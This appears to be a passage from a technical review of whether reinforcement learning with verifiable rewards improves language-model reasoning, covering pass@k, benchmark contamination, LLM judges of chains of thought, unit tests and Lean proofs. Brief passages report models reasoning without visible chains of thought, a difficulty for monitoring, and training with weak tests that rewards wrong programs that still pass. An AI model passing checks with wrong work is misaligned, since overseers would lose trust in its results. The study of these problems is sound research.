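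This is strong evidence that the Qwen models were trained on many of these problems. It is less certain that they also memorized the answers, because a model could reconstruct the missing text and then solve the problem properly, and many of the answers came with coherent reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues think the training data probably included solutions as well, because some outputs contained well-structured derivations and program code.

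Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a second audit, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Given only the first 80% of each problem, three Qwen models correctly answered 58% to 60% of MATH-500 problems but at most 3.3% of AIME 2025 problems. The Qwen models were not consistently better than a Llama model at completing factual questions from SimpleQA, so they aren't simply better at completing questions in general.

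A failed completion does not prove that the benchmark was absent from the model's training data. Tu and colleagues note that the test can miss a problem that appeared there in different words. The test also checks only the most probable continuation, whereas pass@1,024 would count an answer that the model recalls once in several hundred attempts. To apply the test to the RLVR dispute, one would have to repeat it with as many samples as the pass@k curve uses.

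Contamination affects RL-trained models as well as base models, because an RL-trained model retains answers its base model memorized, and training can make them easier to recall. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. The same training had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Part of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the prompt format, and they attribute much of the rest to memorized answers. Some of an RL-trained model's advantage at k = 1 could therefore come from better recall, and some of a base model's successes at large k could come from memorized answers it rarely recalls.

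The researchers generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations to avoid this problem. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only when the rewards were accurate. Many answers have long decimals, which made exact matches nearly impossible, so the reward gave partial credit for close answers. After training, the model's reward exceeded the starting model's best in 16 attempts. RLVR can therefore produce gains on new problems that 16 samples from the starting model do not match. But in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of samples to catch up with the trained models.

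The simplest safeguard against recalled answers is to use problems published after the model's cutoffs for both pretraining and RLVR. Such benchmarks are often small (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems), and they remain unseen only until the next generation of models trains on them. New problems can also closely resemble old ones.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole crossover, because the base models also overtook the RL-trained ones on Minerva, where Qwen2.5-7B completed only one of 272 problems. But on AIME24 and MATH-500, a rare correct answer from a Qwen model is weak evidence of reasoning unless the written solution is sound or the model can also solve altered versions of the problem.

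### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A flawed chain of thought does not prove that a correct answer was lucky or remembered, because a model computes internally before it produces each token, and some of the work behind an answer may never appear in the text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

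Jumps in reasoning are especially hard to interpret. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers 245 without showing any calculation, it may have guessed, recalled the answer or worked it out without writing the steps. A blind guess would be right about once in a thousand attempts, and the problem dates from 2022, so recall is a serious possibility. But if a newer model gave the right three-digit answer to a fresh problem in 30% of its attempts without writing any steps, neither blind guessing nor recall of that problem could explain it.

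Yue and colleagues used similar reasoning when they kept the AIME24 problems that Qwen2.5-7B often answered correctly without a chain of thought. Unwritten reasoning is probably a minor factor on hard problems for the models in their study. If the ability to reason without writing it out grows with better pretraining, these older, mostly small models should have less of it than the frontier models of 2026.

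A sound chain of thought can also mislead, because a model may recall an answer and then write a valid derivation of it. Tu and colleagues therefore treat chains of thought as a record of behavior rather than an explanation of how the model found its answer. The derivation is still evidence that the model can write a valid solution, which is what coverage is supposed to measure, but the model may not be able to write one for a problem whose answer it has never seen.

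Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing one and letting the model continue. In the Aimeville solution, they could replace 805 with the correct 905 and keep the other error. If the model followed its own arithmetic, it would arrive at 39⅔ and probably start again. If it still answered 73 in most attempts without correcting the other error, something other than the written calculation would be producing the answer.

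## Checking reasoning automatically: CoT-Pass@k

Comparing two models at k = 1,024 on the 30 problems of one AIME produces 61,440 samples, far more than people can read. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used another language model to check the reasoning and based a metric, CoT-Pass@k, on its judgments.

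For each problem, let d be the number of samples that have the correct final answer and a chain of thought that the judge approves. CoT-Pass@k is the usual unbiased estimator with d in place of c:

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

Since d is never larger than c, CoT-Pass@k is never higher than pass@k. Suppose 40 of a model's 1,024 samples have the right answer, but the judge approves only one of them. At k = 128, pass@k for that problem is above 99% and CoT-Pass@k is 12.5%. At k = 1,024 both are 100%, because one approved sample is enough.

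### A gap on AIME but not on every benchmark

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after training with the RLVR algorithm DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. As the judge, they used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, and instructed it to look for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and missing steps, then answer yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and the paper reports three ways of combining the verdicts: any-correct requires at least one yes, majority-correct requires at least two, and all-correct requires three.

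The base model's pass@k caught up with the RL-trained model's as k grew, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On some benchmarks, however, the base model did not catch up when measured by CoT-Pass@k.

| Benchmark | Largest k | Result with CoT-Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | RL-trained model ahead at every k |
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | RL-trained model ahead at every k, by more |
| AMC23 | 1,024 | Little difference at large k |
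| MATH-500 | 128 | Little difference at large k |
| Minerva | 128 | No improvement from RLVR |

On AMC23 and MATH-500, the base model also produced approved solutions to most problems when it had enough attempts. Wen and colleagues say that without knowing its training data, they can't tell whether it worked these solutions out or recalled them from pretraining. They attribute the Minerva result to the training problems, which included no physics and no free-form answers.

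A second pair of models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and its starting model, showed no clear gap at large k on either AIME. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, and Wen and colleagues suspect that this distillation had taught it most of what this kind of RLVR could add. The evidence for a lasting gap in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 problems.

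Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) called pass@k a flawed measure of reasoning in their preprint. In the later conference version, which has the same title, they say only that it can be unreliable for base models on mathematics, and they rely on it for programming tasks.

### The counts for each problem

The conference version also lists how many correct answers and approved solutions each model produced on each AIME problem. The counts use a larger judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the majority rule. The table shows the totals.

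| Problems (of 30) with at least | Base model, 2024 | RL-trained model, 2024 | Base model, 2025 | RL-trained model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| One approved solution | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Ten approved solutions | 10 | 20 | 7 | 16 |

The models reach correct answers on almost the same number of problems. Requiring an approved solution removes 25 problems from the base model's total across the two years, but only 7 from the RL-trained model's.

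Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this gap. The RL-trained model had approved solutions to every problem for which the base model had one, plus eight more problems in 2024 and 14 more in 2025. If each model were equally likely to be the only one with an approved solution to a problem, a split as one-sided as 8 to 0 would occur about once in 128 comparisons. The last row of the table shows that the gap also doesn't depend on problems with only a few approved solutions.

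The base model may still be able to solve the other problems soundly, because 1,024 samples can miss a rare success. On the second problem of the first 2025 paper, the judge approved 978 of the RL-trained model's 1,024 samples and none of the base model's. The base model's true approval rate could still be as high as 0.29%. RLVR made approved solutions to this problem at least 300 times as common, but the base model might still produce one if sampled a few thousand times.

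Most of the base model's unapproved answers weren't blind guesses either. In 14 of the 25 cases where it had correct answers but no approved solution, it had at least four correct answers, which uniform guessing would produce only 2% of the time. On one 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times, while uniform guessing would give it about once. The RL-trained model gave the right answer 154 times. The judge approved 136 of the RL-trained model's solutions and none of the base model's. The base model must have had some systematic way of reaching that answer, such as a flawed shortcut, a calculation it didn't write down, or a valid method it explained too briefly for the judge.

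The judge also rejected many of the RL-trained model's solutions that reached the right answer. On one 2024 problem, the model was right in 1,010 of 1,024 attempts, but only 48 of the solutions passed. On another, 483 solutions had the right answer and one of them passed.

Wen and colleagues checked some of the original 8B judge's rejections by hand, and one of their printed examples is a clear false positive. In this problem, each corner of a regular octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. For zero to four blue corners, the numbers of colorings that work are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. The base model got 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. Both lists add up to 115, so its final answer was right although three of its five counts were wrong.

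The checks focused on problems where the base model gave a few correct answers but the judge approved none of its solutions. They can therefore reveal sound solutions that the judge wrongly rejected, but not unsound ones that it approved.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, raises the share of sound chains of thought under certain conditions. Sound chains must be more likely than unsound ones to lead to the right answer, and the groups of samples must be large and contain both right and wrong answers.

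If s is the current share of sound chains, the average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. Sound chains score (1 − s)(α − β) above this average, and unsound ones score s(α − β) below it. GRPO makes samples with above-average rewards more probable, so it favors sound chains overall.

This holds on average, but training still reinforces unsound chains that reach the right answer. Once every answer in a group is right, the rewards no longer distinguish unsound chains from sound ones. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered many training problems correctly almost every time. On those problems, the median share of correct answers with an approved chain was still only about 0.7.

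The theorem also doesn't show whether RLVR adds new abilities. Suppose the base model already solves a problem soundly in 1% of attempts and training raises this to 60%. The share of sound chains has risen as the theorem predicts, but both models have a CoT-Pass@1,024 of nearly 100%. Yue and colleagues describe this kind of change, in which the model more often uses a skill it already had. The theorem applies only to the training problems, and Wen and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee any improvement on new ones.

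### How judge errors add up

CoT-Pass@k needs only one approved sample per problem, so it is very sensitive to false approvals. Suppose a model never solves a certain kind of problem soundly, but 1% of its samples reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the judge approves 10% of these, each sample has a 0.1% chance of earning false credit. With 1,024 samples, the model gets credit for 64% of such problems. The table gives this percentage for other approval rates.

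| Faulty solutions the judge approves | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 12.0 | 64.1 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 68.6 | 100.0 |

If a judge approves 10% of faulty solutions, the falsely credited share at k = 1,024 is about the same as it would be at k = 102 without a judge. To keep that share below 5% in this example, the judge could approve no more than about 0.5% of faulty solutions.

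If the judge's errors are independent, asking it three times reduces a 10% chance of approving a faulty solution to 0.1% under the all-correct rule and 2.8% under the majority rule. At k = 1,024, the falsely credited share would then be 1% or 25%, respectively, instead of 64%. But if the judge misses the same error every time, asking it again doesn't help. Wen and colleagues assume independence when they calculate that the all-correct rule makes false approvals exponentially rarer.

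False approvals can hide a real advantage for the RL-trained model if the base model has more faulty solutions with right answers. False rejections make the RL-trained model's advantage look larger than it is when they fall mainly on the base model. If the base model solves a problem soundly in 0.2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts. A judge that wrongly rejects four fifths of those solutions reduces the measured chance to 34%.

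The two models write very differently, so their rejection rates could differ too. On the training problems, the median length of an approved solution was 862 tokens for the base model and 2,266 for the RL-trained model. The judge is told to count missing steps as errors, and a short solution is more likely to skip steps that a mathematician wouldn't need spelled out. The judges also disagreed more about the RL-trained model's solutions. Wen and colleagues think its errors are subtler and easier to miss, which would also favor the RL-trained model.

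### An audit with deliberately damaged solutions

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges notice errors whose location is known. They started with 720 correctly answered solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models. These came in equal numbers from five sets of problems: AIME 2026 in English, Turkish and Portuguese, the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad, and Portuguese national exams. A program made four damaged copies of each solution:

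- **Changed number.** One number between 40% and 70% of the way through becomes a slightly different one. The final answer stays correct.
- **Missing ending.** The last quarter of the reasoning disappears, and the correct final answer follows the gap.
- **Wrong answer.** The final answer changes, but the reasoning doesn't.
- **Consistent wrong answer.** The same wrong number replaces the correct answer everywhere in the solution.

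Three models judged every version: DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the 8B judge from the original paper. Each was given the original instructions, with two small additions for problems in Turkish or Portuguese. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted under the majority rule.

| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
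| Changed number | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Missing ending | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Wrong answer | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any of the judges, and removing the ending had only a small effect. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong answer, but rejected fewer of them when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges' verdicts depend largely on whether the reasoning and the final answer agree. The original judge didn't follow this pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers.

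The stricter rules didn't help. V4-Flash approved solutions with a changed number in about 93.1% of individual judgments. If its verdicts were independent and every solution were equally likely to pass, 81% of the solutions would receive three approvals. 90% did, so when it missed an error once, it usually missed it every time. Under the all-correct rule, the original judge accepted 67% of the solutions with a missing ending but only 36% of the complete ones. The rule counts a missing verdict as a rejection, and this judge often failed to state one, so it may have finished more often on the shorter texts.

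The judges missed the errors in all three problem languages. However, the solutions to the Turkish and Portuguese problems were in English or a mixture of languages, so the audit provides little evidence of how well the judges check reasoning written entirely in Turkish or Portuguese.

### What the audit means for the AIME gap

Changing a number is a mild test, because a human reader might treat the change as a typing error if the later steps still use the correct value. The judge should have rejected such a solution, since the instructions ask for solutions free of errors, but accepting it does little harm if the question is whether the model can solve the problem. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether the later steps depended on the changed numbers. Some solutions may also have reached the answer before the missing quarter and used the rest to check it.

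The two versions with wrong answers show what influences the judges, but CoT-Pass@k never credits a solution with a wrong answer. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often a judge approves the most damaging kind of solution, one with the right answer but an entirely invalid argument.

The judges do reject many real solutions. In another part of the audit, Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the correct answers from four Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% for newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. On average, pass@64 was 19.7 points higher than CoT-Pass@64 for the older models and 4.1 points higher for the newer ones. Wen and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model as their base model, so their gap comes from the older generation, for which the choice of metric still makes a difference.

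Taşaltı and colleagues read the small difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k for newer models as a sign that CoT-Pass@k adds almost nothing. But even a perfect judge would produce a small difference if the newer models reasoned soundly, and the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined suggest that frontier models mostly do. The newer models also had many more correct answers per problem, so the judge rarely rejected all the correct answers to a problem.

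Some of the remaining difference came from judges running out of tokens. When Gemma 4 judged solutions that the Qwen3.5 models wrote in thinking mode, it reached its token limit in 33% to 54% of judgments on the competition problems. With Gemma 4 as the judge, CoT-Pass@64 was 5.7 points lower than pass@64 across the newer models in thinking mode. Counting the unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93% of that difference.

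The conference version by Wen and colleagues, which came out before the audit, defends the 8B judge by comparing it with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both produced the same gap on AIME, and their verdicts typically correlated at around 0.7 with the 8B judge's. Taşaltı and colleagues object that judges would also agree if they all followed the final answer. But Wen and colleagues calculated the correlations only from solutions with correct answers, so whether the answer is right can't explain the agreement. Something else in the solutions must explain it, which could be the quality of the reasoning, but also length, style or how well the reasoning matches the answer.

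The AIME gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in the written solutions. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from sounder reasoning, because nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly approve or reject solutions from these two models.

### Step-level benchmarks and logic checkers

Taşaltı and colleagues cite two benchmarks with known step errors, ProcessBench and PRMBench, on which models trained to score steps are weak at locating the faulty one. On another benchmark, C2-Faith, judges are much better at noticing that a solution contains an error than at finding it. CoT-Pass@k only requires the judge to notice an error, so poor scores for locating errors overstate the difficulty of the judge's task.

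*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which Taşaltı and colleagues also discuss, tests judges on solutions that pair correct answers with invalid reasoning, which is closer to what CoT-Pass@k requires. Frontier judges accepted up to half of these solutions as flawless, far above the 0.5% that the earlier example allows at k = 1,024.

A logic checker replaces part of the judge's assessment with a proof. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of a chain of thought into formal logic. A program called Z3 then checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, the step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" follows from his birth in 2005 and the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, but the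 claim that he is at most 15 doesn't. The system rejects a solution if any step contradicts earlier ones, lacks support or can't be translated into logic.

Feng and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Solutions that pass | Correct answers among those that pass | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
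| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

The checker rejects 44% of the solutions with correct answers on ProofWriter and more than 80% on SARA. The study doesn't report how many of the rejected solutions were sound. A strict checker can still be useful for pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem soundly in 1% of attempts and the checker passes a fifth of those solutions, the chance of at least one pass in 1,024 attempts is 87%. Rarely approving unsound solutions therefore matters more than approving most sound ones, as long as the checker is equally strict with both models.

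It is unknown how often VeriCoT approves unsound reasoning, because a correct answer in a solution that passes doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. The system guarantees only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can mistranslate a step or supply a bad premise. They also didn't test VeriCoT on competition mathematics. Proof checkers avoid the translation problem there only if the model writes its solution in a formal language from the start.

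Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, keep a language model as judge but change its task. They cut a solution at several points, have a model write a deliberately flawed continuation from each point, and ask the judge whether the original or the flawed continuation is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the original wins, multiplied by the judge's confidence that the solution leads to the correct answer. Because both continuations have the same beginning and a similar style, the judge can't choose between them by how familiar the writing looks. But a flawed solution can still beat a worse one, so the method is better suited to ranking solutions than to deciding which ones should count in CoT-Pass@k.

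### Testing a judge before using it

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how it responds to inserted errors, and report CoT-Pass@k next to pass@k under several token limits. Inserted errors are easy to make and their locations are known, but a convincing test would also need real solutions from the models being compared. Mathematicians would have to label three kinds: sound solutions, including short and untidy ones; solutions with harmless slips; and solutions whose right answers depend on invalid arguments.

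The test should report false approvals and false rejections separately for each model, and preferably for easy and hard problems. It also has to be large, because a judge must reject about 600 unsound solutions without approving any to show with 95% confidence that it approves fewer than 0.5% of them. Repeated verdicts on one solution don't count as separate tests, because the judge may make the same mistake each time.

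For the AIME comparison, a much smaller check would be informative. In the counts from gpt-oss-120b, the RL-trained model has ten problems with between one and nine approved solutions, and the base model has seven. These problems are the most vulnerable to false approvals, and they have only 49 approved solutions in total, so mathematicians could read them all. They could also read the base model's 160 unapproved solutions to the 2025 problem that the base model answered correctly slightly more often than the RL-trained model, to see whether the judge wrongly rejected any.

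## Programs and formal proofs, where guessing is harder

Most mathematics benchmarks check only a short final answer, but a program has to produce the right output on every test, and a formal proof has to satisfy a proof checker at every step. If each of ten tests has one right answer from 0 to 999, a program that prints a random whole number in that range each time would pass all ten about once in 10^30 attempts. If lucky final answers alone explained the crossover, it should disappear on these tasks.

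### Conflicting results on code

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues cite their coding results as evidence against lucky guessing. They tested two RL-trained models. Code-R1 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

They compared each model with its starting model on 279 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench v5. They also tested Code-R1 and its starting model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of shorter programming tasks. They describe the trends as highly consistent with those in mathematics, where the curves cross. In one block of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, Code-R1's starting model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20.

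Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *AceReason-Nemotron*. They used RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics, then code, then mathematics again. On LiveCodeBench v6, whose problems date from February to May 2025, average accuracy rose from 34.1% to 44.1%. The trained model's pass@k stayed about 10 points higher than the starting model's at every k from 1 to 1,024. The starting model therefore failed all 1,024 attempts on at least a tenth of the problems, although its chance of solving each one could still be as high as 0.29% per attempt.

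They chose this benchmark because its large answer space and good tests make correct answers hard to guess. Wen and colleagues cite the lasting gap as a sign that the base model is "likely guessing", but the experiment doesn't show this. A lead on code combined with a crossover on AIME would have supported that reading. However, the AIME comparison stopped at k = 64, where blind guessing solves only about 6% of problems, and the RL-trained models were ahead there too.

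Guessing also can't explain why the two groups disagree about code, since both used unit tests. The type of starting model doesn't explain it either, because DeepCoder and AceReason-Nemotron both started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark versions differ, but Chen, Yang and colleagues also found a lead on v5 up to k = 64. Their 7B model solved 30 v5 problems that its starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. But 64 attempts may be too few to reach a crossover.

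Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. Chen, Yang and colleagues made only one weight update for each batch of samples, because two or four updates quickly made outputs less varied. In the later stage of code training, they removed problems that had become easy, raised the sampling temperature (which makes outputs more varied) from 0.6 to 1.0, and doubled the samples per problem from 8 to 16. These choices should help with problems the model rarely solves, and those problems determine pass@k at large k. When Yue and colleagues increased the samples per problem from 8 to 32 in their mathematics experiments, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL-trained one.

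The tests used in training may also matter. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that some wrong programs for DeepCoder's training problems passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones. When they added problems with weak tests to their own training data, accuracy on the evaluation set dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore unusual inputs or to write programs that were too slow. Weak tests could have reduced DeepCoder's coverage, but no experiment has retrained DeepCoder with better tests and compared its pass@k curve.

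### Formal proofs before and after reinforcement learning

A formal proof is a program in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The model receives a theorem in that language and writes a series of commands, called tactics, that reduce the theorem to simpler goals until none remain. Lean then checks the whole proof. The main comparisons of formal provers before and after RLVR start from models already fine-tuned on Lean proofs, so they show what RLVR adds to a trained prover rather than to a base model.

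He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The RL-trained model was well ahead of its starting model from k = 1 to k = 16 but fell behind at large k (the largest tested was 512). Every success was a complete proof accepted by Lean, so lucky final answers can't have caused this crossover. Its size is uncertain, because they computed pass@512 from a single set of 512 samples per theorem. With 200 theorems, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 5 points.

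To explain the result, they calculated what happens if training raises every success probability p by a fifth. For a theorem with p = 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 is already almost 100%. For a theorem with p = 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Gains at large k must therefore come from theorems the model seldom proves.

He et al. took the correct proofs sampled for 800 training theorems and compared their probabilities before and after GRPO training. The proofs that were already the most likely usually became more likely, but the rarest almost never did.

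They then changed the reward so that a correct proof earned up to a quarter less if it was among the model's most probable outputs. They also increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Together, these changes raised pass@k substantially at large k but lowered it slightly at k = 1 and k = 2. The stronger penalty alone prevented the decline but brought little improvement over the starting model. In a larger training run with the new reward and two updates per batch, pass@128 on the held-out theorems was 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for the starting model.

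The starting model's developers had also trained it with GRPO, and *their* RL-trained version kept its lead on one benchmark up to a very large k. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports results on 244 high-school and competition theorems from miniF2F and 186 undergraduate theorems from ProofNet.

| Benchmark | k | Before RLVR (%) | After RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 128 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
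| miniF2F | 3,200 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| miniF2F | 25,600 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| miniF2F | 102,400 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| ProofNet | 128 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| ProofNet | 3,200 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| ProofNet | 25,600 | 23.7 | 23.7 |

On miniF2F, the RLVR-trained model solves seven more theorems than the starting model at k = 102,400. At k = 25,600, where the developers repeated the measurement, the gap is nearly three times the combined spread of the two scores, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. The developers conclude that RLVR improved the model's fundamental ability. The ProofNet results are less favorable, because the starting model catches up by k = 25,600.

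He and colleagues tested this RL-trained model on their own 200 theorems, where it scored 87.5% at k = 128, against 83.1% for the model both training runs started from. A difference in benchmarks therefore probably doesn't explain why their own standard GRPO run did worse. That run used different training theorems, a lower learning rate and a shorter output limit. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because DeepSeek has not released its training theorems and some of the 200 could be among them.

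Results for other provers at smaller k are mixed. In *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), pass@1 kept rising as RLVR continued, while pass@32 leveled off. Averaging the trained weights with the starting model's raised pass@32, up to a point, which suggests that training had removed some useful variety. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), ordinary RLVR brought no gain at k = 32 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been through RLVR. A version that used the checker's feedback while writing a proof gained 1 point at k = 32 and 2 points at k = 128. Its lead grew with k, but both values of k are far below those at which the starting model caught up on ProofNet.

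### A prover that seemed unable to prove anything

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) compared the RL-trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with its base model. The base model proved none of the 244 miniF2F theorems in 64 attempts each, and 59% of its outputs contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Burton concludes that RLVR created the ability to prove theorems.

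Burton's result shows that the base model seldom or never writes a valid proof without examples, but the developers' own tests show that it can write valid proofs when given examples. With three example proofs in the prompt, the same base model proved 29.7% of the theorems at k = 128 and 42.2% at k = 6,400. That is still fewer than the RL-trained model proved with only 32 attempts (50.0%). However, the model also went through supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, and the fine-tuned version already proved 48.2% at k = 32.

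Burton also found that the RL-trained model solved 42 theorems at k = 32 and no more at k = 64. For nearly half of the theorems, all the sampled proofs began with the same tactic. Burton then varied the prompt by supplying different opening tactics and short hints, and the model solved 60 theorems with 64 attempts at each. Repeated sampling from one prompt had therefore missed proofs that the model could complete when given a different opening or a hint.

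Burton's figures are weak evidence of how the model behaves under its developers' settings. Burton measured 17% at k = 32, about a third of the score the developers reported. Burton's runs used a lower temperature and half the output limit, and may have lost many valid proofs. In the developers' tests, the model's coverage kept rising up to k = 102,400.

### When wrong programs pass the tests

A program can pass all its unit tests and still be wrong on inputs they don't cover. The original tests in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks accepted some wrong programs, so the EvalPlus project (2023) added many more tests to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Larger test sets accept fewer wrong programs, but they may still accept some.

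Weak tests inflate pass@k more as k grows, because a single wrong program that passes is enough for the problem to count as solved. A judge's false approvals have the same effect in CoT-Pass@k. If a model never writes a correct program for a problem but 0.5% of its wrong ones pass, pass@1,024 is over 99%.

Weak tests can also favor the model that writes a wider range of wrong programs, just as lucky guessing favors the model with more varied answers. This could explain part of the code crossover, even though whole programs are hard to guess. Researchers would have to rerun the passing programs on stronger tests to find out, especially for problems where only the starting model passed.

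Tests can also reject correct programs. Some problems have several valid outputs, and a simple comparison with one stored output rejects the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues removed such problems from their training data, along with problems whose official solution failed the supplied tests. When they deliberately included unreliable tests of this kind, accuracy stopped improving at a lower level during training. In an evaluation, the same fault lowers coverage and could favor models that happen to follow the expected output format.

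### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker like Lean's verifies that a proof derives the formal statement from the accepted axioms, as long as the evaluation rejects placeholders and added axioms. Formal proofs therefore don't need a judge like the one used in CoT-Pass@k. The checker doesn't show how the model found the proof or whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

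A model can find a short proof by luck because some Lean tactics run their own search. A single command such as "norm_num" or "nlinarith" can sometimes finish a proof that would take a person several lines of calculation, so a model that tries the common tactics one after another can prove some theorems without much understanding of them. Running each of these tactics on every theorem and reporting how many it proves would be the formal counterpart to a list of common answers. Burton made a related check on 24 theorems that the RL-trained model solved only with help from the varied prompts. The supplied tactic essentially completed the proof by itself for three of them, while the model had to add real steps for the other 21.

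The result also depends on the version of Lean. Burton used the older version that DeepSeek had trained the model on, because newer versions have more powerful automatic tactics. If a model's coverage rises after a Lean update, the gain may come from better tactics rather than a better model.

Search can also use the checker's feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2 can revise a failed proof after reading Lean's error messages. With up to five revisions and a longer context, it averaged 92.7% on miniF2F at k = 32, slightly above the 92.2% it reached at k = 8,192 without revision. Removing the error messages lowered the score significantly. These successes depend on both the model and the checker's feedback, and each "attempt" can include several tries, so k isn't comparable with its value in ordinary sampling.

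A model can also produce a valid proof from memory. The supervised training in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* used ProofNet's validation theorems. The model searched for proofs of these theorems, then trained on the ones that Lean accepted. At k = 128, the base model did worse on the validation theorems than on the test theorems (6.6% against 9.7%), but the fine-tuned model did better on them (19.9% against 15.9%). All the counted proofs were valid, but part of the gain on the validation set probably came from training on the same theorems.

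Finally, the translation of a problem into Lean can be wrong. If the formal version contains contradictory assumptions, such as x > 2 and x < 1, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. If it leaves out a necessary assumption, the theorem may be impossible to prove. Burton suspects that missing assumptions and ambiguous statements account for some of the 117 miniF2F theorems that two other provers failed to prove in up to 32 attempts. Most of the theorems that He and colleagues used came from an automatically translated collection, although they kept only ones that another system had proved. That filter removes impossible statements but not those with contradictory assumptions. *Goedel-Prover-V2* instead assembles 360 olympiad-level problems whose formal statements people checked, which guards against both kinds of error.

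## How sampling settings change the result

Burton and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 report very different scores from the same weights under different sampling settings. A model's success probability depends on more than its weights. The weights produce a score for every possible next token, and the evaluator decides how to turn those scores into text, what prompt to use, when to stop and whether to provide tools. Pass@k measures the combined result of these choices. If two models respond differently to the same settings, changing the settings can make their pass@k curves cross or stop crossing.

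### Temperature

At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Temperatures below 1 favor the tokens that are already likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every sample is the same.

Suppose a solution needs an unlikely token at three points. At temperature 1, the model has a 10% chance of choosing that token each time and a 90% chance of choosing a single alternative. The solution also contains 500 routine tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of an error that makes the solution fail.

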